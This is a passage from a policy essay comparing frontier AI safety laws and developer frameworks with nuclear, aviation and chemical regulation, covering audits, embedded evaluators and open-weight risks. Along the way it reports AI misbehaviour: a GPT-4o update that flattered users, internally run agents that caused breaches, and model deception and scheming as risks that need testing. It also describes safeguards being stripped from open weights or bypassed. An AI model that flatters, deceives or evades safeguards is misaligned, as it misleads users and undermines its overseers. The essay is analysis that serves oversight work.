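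The public launch is also a late date to count from, because a company may already be using the model internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some will never be released. They recommend testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before internal use begins. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026, about six weeks before it announced the model and offered it to a limited group of organisations.

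Under SB 53, "deploy" means giving a model to a third party, so staff can use a model for months before its public report is due. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use. But a summary is due only every three months, so a model like Mythos Preview could go from first internal use to release between two summaries. It would be better to require a short notice to the state before staff or agents start using a more capable model widely.

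### When is an updated model a new one?

A count of launches misses updates released under an existing model's name. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In April 2025 it released an update that led the model to flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses, then began withdrawing it three days later. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good. The company later found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases.

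The flattery episode shows how a modest round of training can change a model's behaviour for millions of people, although flattery would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Adding tools can matter as much as training. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a web browser and a command line, and applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution.

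California's SB 53 lets each developer decide when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, but requires it to describe how it decides. Two developers could therefore make the same change, and only one would have to report it. DLA Piper notes that the law also doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework.

The version of Anthropic's policy that applied in 2025 required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also reflects better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition but ran tests anyway. The six-month condition catches small changes that add up, though the company launched a model every 55 days on average that year.

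The FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of model weights and a new feature. New tools would usually qualify as features, and memory probably would too. Whether further training counts is less clear, because it changes the model more than how the developer deploys it. The Commerce Department would have to settle that question by regulation within 180 days of the act becoming law.

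The proposed definition is also circular. A developer has to assess the risk if the change makes an assessment necessary, but it may not know whether an assessment is necessary until it has done one. The nuclear rule avoids this by requiring the operator to evaluate the change first and justify in writing any decision not to seek approval.

The EU code is closer to the nuclear approach because it focuses on what the model can do. It lists further training, additional tools and more computing power per answer as changes that can require an updated report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

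AI regulators could add fixed categories of changes that always or never count as material, as offshore regulators do. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change to its safety case, and drilling or altering a well never is, because wells have their own notification rules. AI regulators could list releasing weights, letting an agent spend money and giving it access to outside computer systems as always material, and correcting a spelling mistake in a model's instructions as never material. Developers would then need to judge only the cases in between.

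### Changing the plan when it starts to bind

Developers have revised their frameworks often. Their published versions include these changes:

| Date | Developer | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a higher threshold for weapons and separated two levels of AI research ability |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion as a tracked risk; allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
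| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the insider threats that its level 3 security had to stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and extended its reviews to some internal uses |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind; added regular risk reports |

Some of these changes were useful. Google DeepMind covered risks that its earlier framework had left out, and Anthropic's separate thresholds let it match safeguards more closely to a model's abilities. A law that made every revision slow or embarrassing would encourage developers to keep poor tests, or to write vague frameworks that never needed revising.

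Anthropic's May 2025 change is harder to defend because of its timing. The revised security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Such employees are very hard to stop, so the new wording may have been more realistic. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it would have had to meet it. The revision is dated 14 May, eight days before the company launched Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

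SB 53 was not yet law, but its 30-day rule would have let Anthropic wait until 13 June, three weeks after the launch, to explain a change like this. Under the EU code, the AI Office would have had the new version by 21 May, early enough to ask questions before the launch but not to investigate.

The February 2026 revision was a larger retreat. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It now argued that pausing alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace, which might make the world less safe. This argument is serious and may be correct. But the revision also shows that a promise to pause offers little assurance if the company can withdraw it when pausing would put it at a competitive disadvantage. In exchange, the company committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The reports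 give outsiders more information but don't replace a commitment to pause.

OpenAI's clause about rivals said it would adjust its safeguards only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly announcing the adjustment and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions. An offshore operator, by contrast, would need the regulator's approval to weaken its safety case, even if a neighbouring platform had a worse one.

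Under the last criterion of the nuclear rule, a reactor operator may improve its method of safety analysis without approval unless the new method makes the plant look safer than the old one did. In that case the operator needs approval, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. A similar rule for AI would let developers tighten a threshold or add a test immediately, but they would need permission before raising a threshold, dropping a risk from their plans or narrowing a security standard.

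Where no regulator can give permission, a law could reverse the order of SB 53's 30-day rule by requiring the developer to publish a weaker commitment and its reasons at least 30 days before relying on it. The developer would also have to assess any model it had already begun training under the old version. The FRONTIER Act would keep California's order, with the justification due up to 30 days after the change, but it would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A developer could not then weaken its framework below that minimum.

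## Who can check the plans when the regulated firms produce the hazard science?

If a developer needed permission to loosen a safeguard, someone would have to know enough to judge the request. Frontier AI has very few developers, and they hold most of the knowledge about their own models. The small number of developers and their hold on that knowledge are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other.

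Safety plans are harder to compare when there are few firms. If 199 out of 200 ammonia stores list a certain valve failure as a hazard, an inspector can ask why the last one doesn't without being an expert on valves. With half a dozen AI developers, an inspector is less likely to spot an omission, particularly if they all leave out the same thing. The regulator also has stronger reasons not to stop one of them. Customers of a closed chemical plant can usually buy elsewhere, but a long shutdown at a leading AI developer would disrupt businesses across the economy and probably some of the government's own work.

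The knowledge problem would exist even with a thousand developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in their Carnegie study that SB 53 relies on companies that "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". The companies also own the unreleased models, the computers that run them and the logs. If a developer reports that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, its evidence may be a test it designed and ran on a model nobody else has used. Few people could check such a claim, and they move between research, government and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie study, one co-author has joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

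The large airliner industry is a closer match for AI than American nuclear power. Nuclear power has few operators, but much of its science is public. Very few companies make large airliners, and each knows far more about its new designs than anyone else does.

### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says a presidential panel had recommended it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts INPO's membership at 27. INPO has no legal powers, but the NRC report says the industry gave it ample authority to press individual companies to change.

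INPO evaluates each American nuclear plant every two years (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO writes up any large enough gap for the plant to fix. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, output and events, so a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)). Comparing reactors partly makes up for the small number of firms, because there are far more reactors than companies.

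A presentation published by CSIS explains how INPO avoids becoming too close to the companies it oversees. The industry helps draft the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. INPO reports its findings to chief executives as well as plant managers. It also rates each plant and shares the ratings privately with the heads of the other companies, so they can see which company is putting the rest at risk.

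Operators accepted this because an accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the subject *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators also had money at stake. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, points out that American liability law makes the plants insurers of one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

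American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often. INPO wasn't the only cause of this improvement, since the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and better-run companies bought many of the weaker plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's president resigned early in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better once the shutdown was costing the owner money every day. When INPO's leaders described their methods to the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said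 that any similar body for oil companies would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### Could AI developers do the same?

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another and could learn from the nuclear industry. But he also says that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. A nuclear operator, by contrast, gained nothing by copying a neighbour's sloppy maintenance, so it had good reason to complain about it.

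Most American electricity companies were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. Some now compete and still cooperate. Reliabilityweb describes an Exelon engineer who spent a week advising the River Bend plant, owned by a competitor, Entergy. But an AI engineer who spent a week inside a rival's training programme might learn its most valuable secrets. The rival would also have reason to suspect the engineer's motives, because a critical report could delay a competing product.

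AI developers could still review one another in areas where they have few secrets to lose, such as isolating test systems or protecting model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's models. These assessments were voluntary, and neither company could make the other act on the results.

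### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The agency used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them, and the FAA supervised the system as a whole. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

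The inquiries into the two MAX crashes focused on MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed it to move the tailplane by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that employees had misled the FAA about the change.

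The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report found that Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

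Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX case that delegation and self-certification create dangerous conflicts of interest. They are right, but an aviation regulator can't easily avoid these conflicts. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act for it, and it must review critical assumptions about a new design before delegating the work. The law also forbids managers to interfere with those employees.

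American state AI laws give regulators less than the FAA had even before the crashes. Under these laws, no employee of an AI developer acts for the state or has a general duty to report bad test results to it. A law could give a few employees that duty and protect them from dismissal. The state would also need officials who could understand their reports.

### Where the nuclear regulator got its own evidence

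Nuclear officials could question companies' calculations because the government paid for its own experiments. The tests in which emergency coolant failed to reach a small model core took place at a government laboratory in Idaho. When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it gave the new agency its own research office.

Researchers in Idaho then built a small working reactor, with a heat output of 50 megawatts, to repeat the test under more realistic conditions. From 1978 to 1985 they ran a series of experiments in which they cut off or drained its coolant. In the large-break tests, the emergency cooling worked and the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. These and other results led the NRC to allow more realistic calculations in 1988. The regulator could safely relax a rule, as well as tighten one, because it had its own evidence.

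Government laboratories wrote computer programs that simulate reactor accidents, and staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use them to check applicants' figures. Operators' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but the operators don't choose its experiments.

An AI regulator would not need to build an equivalent of that small reactor. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but testing a copy of the developer's model would cost far less. If the regulator held its own copy of the weights, thieves would have another target, so it might be safest for government staff to run their tests on the developer's computers, using methods the developer has not seen. They would need legal authority to run these tests and enough computing time to get the model to perform at its best.

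### Who outside the companies knows enough?

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the nearest public equivalents. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In some pilots, developers also showed them internal documents and their models' written reasoning. But the arrangements were voluntary. The British institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, less than it would cost to train one model to the American compute threshold at the prices used earlier.

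Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have much of the skill needed to check the plans, but usually too little access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. They typically tested it once, although the developer might change it soon afterwards, and few looked at how the company made its safety decisions.

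Academic researchers depend less on the companies' goodwill when they work with open-weight models, because they can examine the models' internals and publish whatever they find. They can discover general weaknesses, such as a kind of training that makes models more deceptive, but they can't establish whether a particular closed model has such a weakness or whether its developer's monitoring would catch it.

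Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much an audit proves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about one system | Best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information and fewer unchecked statements, covering the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
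| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, with more claims checked directly | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale is useful because "independently audited" is otherwise vague. A level 1 audit can catch an honest mistake, but a company determined to hide a bad result could probably do so. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them, though the paper proposes strict controls on auditors.

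The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could reach level 2 in some respects, because the auditor will see unredacted documents and examine the developer's internal controls. But an auditor who did not test the model would learn whether the developer had followed its procedures, and very little about whether its results were right.

Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, the year before it collapsed. This conflict of interest is worse in a small industry, where an AI auditor with three equally large clients could lose a third of its income by upsetting one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors, like the one Congress created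 for accountants after Enron. Licensing, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would help remove poor auditors. It would be simpler still for the regulator to choose the auditor and charge the developer.

### Six weeks inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Later that month the company published the areas it wanted outside assessors to test and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

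Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can work at OpenAI, use several models (at least one of them internal) and read selected safety tests, transcripts of past runs and the models' raw reasoning. This is much more access than outsiders usually get, though Transluce says it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI provides computing and facilities, and Transluce takes no other payment.

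OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions before publication. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because agents running internally caused the breaches of 2026. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will disclose publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

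Contact with staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's promise.

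### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach also depended on OpenAI's staff. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI dismissed both around the start of October, along with Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety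 team members* (2026) reports that the company has not published details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

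OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff could tell the people investigating it, and it alone decided whether staff had broken them. Any company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, but even if every dismissal was justified, other employees now have reason to say less to evaluators.

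California's whistleblower protections would only partly solve this problem. They cover safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator such as METR. Federal law protects nuclear workers who give safety information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could similarly protect staff who talk to an approved auditor, while still letting companies punish leaks to competitors.

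### Would resident inspectors be enough?

On-site inspection is much easier when there are few developers. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at more than 50 nuclear sites, usually at least two at each. With 70 inspectors, a regulator could place ten at each of seven AI developers. Some could specialise in one company's systems for several years, which an official covering hundreds of chemical plants could not do.

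The inspectors' legal powers matter as much as their number. NRC rules entitle a resident inspector to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have followed the plant's security and safety procedures. Altman promised evaluators much the same access, but nuclear operators cannot withdraw it because the rules require them to provide it.

| | OpenAI's assessor (Transluce) | Illinois auditor from 2028 | NRC resident inspector |
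|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the person?** | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The developer hires the auditor | The NRC |
| **Who sets the access?** | OpenAI | State law | Federal rules |
| **Who pays?** | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and facilities | The developer | The NRC, largely from operators' fees |
| **What does the public see?** | A report, after OpenAI has requested redactions | A redacted report | Most inspection reports |

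Resident inspectors still miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors and regular INPO evaluations, but neither had found the damage. NRC staff had suspected cracks at such plants and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002.

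Inspectors also have to check that repairs happen. In the 1990s POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

Inspectors could do much of the practical checking at an AI company without settling scientific disputes. They could confirm that a test system has no internet connection, that monitoring is running and that the company reports incidents on time. But they would need the support of a public research programme to judge a claim that a model is not deceiving its developer.

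Even routine inspection would need different tools from those used at a power station. Nobody can read billions of agent runs, so inspectors would have to rely on software. The best software may belong to the developer. Inspectors could test that software by planting harmless fake breaches in the logs and counting how many the developer finds.

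## What can a safety plan do once the hazard has left the operator's control?

Inspectors can monitor a reactor because it stays where its owner built it, and the owner can shut it down. An offshore crew can close the wells, and chemical plant staff can isolate a leaking tank. Industrial safety plans rely on the operator's ability to stop or contain the hazard when other precautions fail.

Even on Piper Alpha, the crew did not control all of the hazard. Pipelines connected the platform to two others, which kept producing for a time after the first explosion, and their oil and gas fed the fire. Britain later required pipelines to have emergency shutdown valves close to each platform. An AI developer has no equivalent way to shut off a model that other people have downloaded.

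A safety case covers "a specific application in a specific operating environment", as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't specify either, because it doesn't know who will run the model, what they will connect it to or how they will change it.

### Where the developer's control ends

A developer has the most control over a hosted model, which customers use through servers run by the developer or a partner. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over roughly ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations, but it could not take back anything the attackers had already stolen.

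Agents can also cause harm inside another organisation's systems. If the agents run on the developer's servers, the developer can stop them and search its logs. But only the other organisation can check what the agents changed and replace its passwords, so it needs a prompt warning. The staff of Australia's Medicare portal did not get one.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on ordinary, harmless data. If the original developer finds a flaw in a model people have already downloaded, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

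Thieves who copy a model's weights have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the developer may not know about the theft. The developer can, however, slow the copying by limiting outgoing network traffic. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills a terabyte, which would take just over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take more than nine days, giving staff longer to notice, though the limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

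| How the hazard gets out | What can the developer still see? | Can it withdraw the model? | What can it repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Accounts and requests, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Yes | Safeguards for every user |
| Agents in other organisations' systems | Its own logs, if it hosts the agents | Yes, if it hosts the agents | Its own safeguards, but not the other organisation's systems |
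| Outside modification | Hosted versions only | Hosted versions only | Downloaded versions only if their users install the repair |
| Published weights | Some download counts and public copies | **No** | Future versions |
| Stolen weights | Possibly nothing | **No** | The security gap, but not the stolen copy |

Tse and colleagues found that many steps in an existing risk framework assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. OpenAI was able to reverse an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The shutdown orders in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not reach the downloaded copies either.

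### How well do safeguards survive modification?

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which builds the safeguard into the weights. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

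Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data appeared to withstand more retraining than earlier studies had tried against their own safeguards. But another team found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because people defending computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

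Researchers have tested these methods against different attacks and measured success differently, so it is hard to tell which work best. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests. Until developers use one, a claim that a model resists tampering means little unless they also report how hard the testers tried to break its safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that retraining take more resources.

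A plan for open-weight release should therefore require the developer to assess the model as if its safeguards were gone. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter thresholds for open release because the developer can't add controls later. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own leading models, helped write their advice.

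Simple techniques, however, got around the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in most of the simulated tests that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is consistent with what the British institute found for Z.ai's previous model.

### How long does one company's caution protect the public?

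Safeguards on a closed model matter less once people can download an equally capable model without them. Estimates of how soon this happens depend on the ability measured.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
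| Barry, 16 October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

For the first two rows, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days, and it will keep growing until one does. Raschka could compare only publicly available models, and developers may have had stronger ones in private.

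The estimated lags for hacking are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's range was lower than the six to ten months it estimated for most of 2025. The US testing body CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. None of these figures measures the lag for biological weapons, which could be quite different.

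Suppose a developer's safeguards stop everyone from using its model for a certain kind of attack. If an open-weight model can do the same thing six months later, an attacker can wait for it. The safeguards still keep newer abilities from the attacker, but they delay access to any particular ability by only about six months. By contrast, a sound ammonia tank at a chemical plant keeps protecting the plant's neighbours even if a plant in another country stores ammonia carelessly.

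A developer can use the time before others release similar models to help defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, and Fasano and colleagues judge that model about as strong as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview.

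Uren (2026) had already argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could limit such abilities to friendly actors any longer. That may be true in the long run, but 10,000 early warnings are a substantial benefit from a delay of a few months.

Predictions of immediate disaster have less support. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is limited, though, because a month is short and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

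Hardware requirements also slow the spread. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Cloud companies that rent out suitable machines could therefore watch for some kinds of misuse. But this obstacle is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that a model on consumer hardware could match the frontier within a year.

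### Products that leave the factory

Some regulators have always dealt with hazards that spread. Stix and colleagues looked at rules for reactors, aircraft, medicines, medical devices, new chemicals, pesticides and dangerous biological agents. They concentrated on the last three because those hazards seemed closest to AI in how fast and how far harm could spread, and in how hard it would be to reverse. That choice was a judgement made for a study of AI use inside companies. The comparison with AI is most convincing for biological agents because they can multiply after they escape, whereas the amount of a chemical increases only if a manufacturer makes more.

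| Product | Check before it spreads | How officials trace it | What they can get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical | Government risk review, with limits on trial sales | Manufacturers' records | Unsold stock, but little that has entered soil or water |
| Pesticide | Permit for field tests, then registration for sale | Registration numbers and sales records | Stock in shops and on farms |
| Dangerous germ | Registration before a laboratory may hold it | Inventories and transfer records | Laboratory samples, but not an outbreak |
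| Medicine | Trials and approval | Batch numbers | Unused doses |
| Open-weight model | Usually the developer's own tests | Partial download records | Copies on cooperative websites |

American approval rules can limit how widely a product spreads before anyone knows enough to allow general sale. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical without the full review must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will supply. It must also show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk.

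Similarly, Casper and colleagues recommend that AI developers offer partial access to a model and watch for unexpected uses before they publish its weights. The developer has to host the model during this stage, because weights shared with even a limited group can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

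Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was sensible, but the company alone decided how long it would last and when the work was done. Later test results suggest an outside reviewer might have asked for more time.

Rules for dangerous germs also cover possession. Stix and colleagues write that an American laboratory must register before it can hold agents such as the Ebola virus, write plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and undergo a security assessment by the Attorney General. It must also report a theft or loss immediately, even if nobody is hurt, which SB 53 does not require for stolen weights. AI law could copy this reporting rule without much difficulty, because a developer can report a theft even if it can't undo it.

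Good records also help after a mistake. In 2015 an American laboratory found that a supposedly dead anthrax sample from an Army facility was alive. Within about two months, officials had traced shipments to more than 80 laboratories. A developer that publishes weights has no comparable list of who has copies, because people can pass them on without telling the developer.

The best example of a recall is that of Tylenol in 1982, after someone put cyanide in capsules in shops around Chicago and killed seven people. The manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles, though the poisoning had happened after the capsules left its factories. The government then required packaging that shows signs of tampering. The recall worked because shops and customers wanted to return the capsules, and nobody could use the capsules already sold to make more.

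A recall of an open-weight model would work for some users. A hospital that learned of a dangerous flaw would probably install a corrected version, so developers should keep a contact list of organisations willing to take part in a recall. Criminals, however, would keep the flawed copy. A recall can therefore reduce accidents but does little against misuse, and this limitation is the main reason to check an open-weight model before release.

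### What openness offers, and what to compare it with

Open-weight models are hard to recall because their developers lack control over them, but this also protects users. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers lost access. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access, and no outside company would have seen its data. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, also benefit from being able to run models this way.

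Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also mentions East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but these are real uses that large AI companies have little reason to serve. Neither use needs the most capable models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier to avoid burdening less capable ones.

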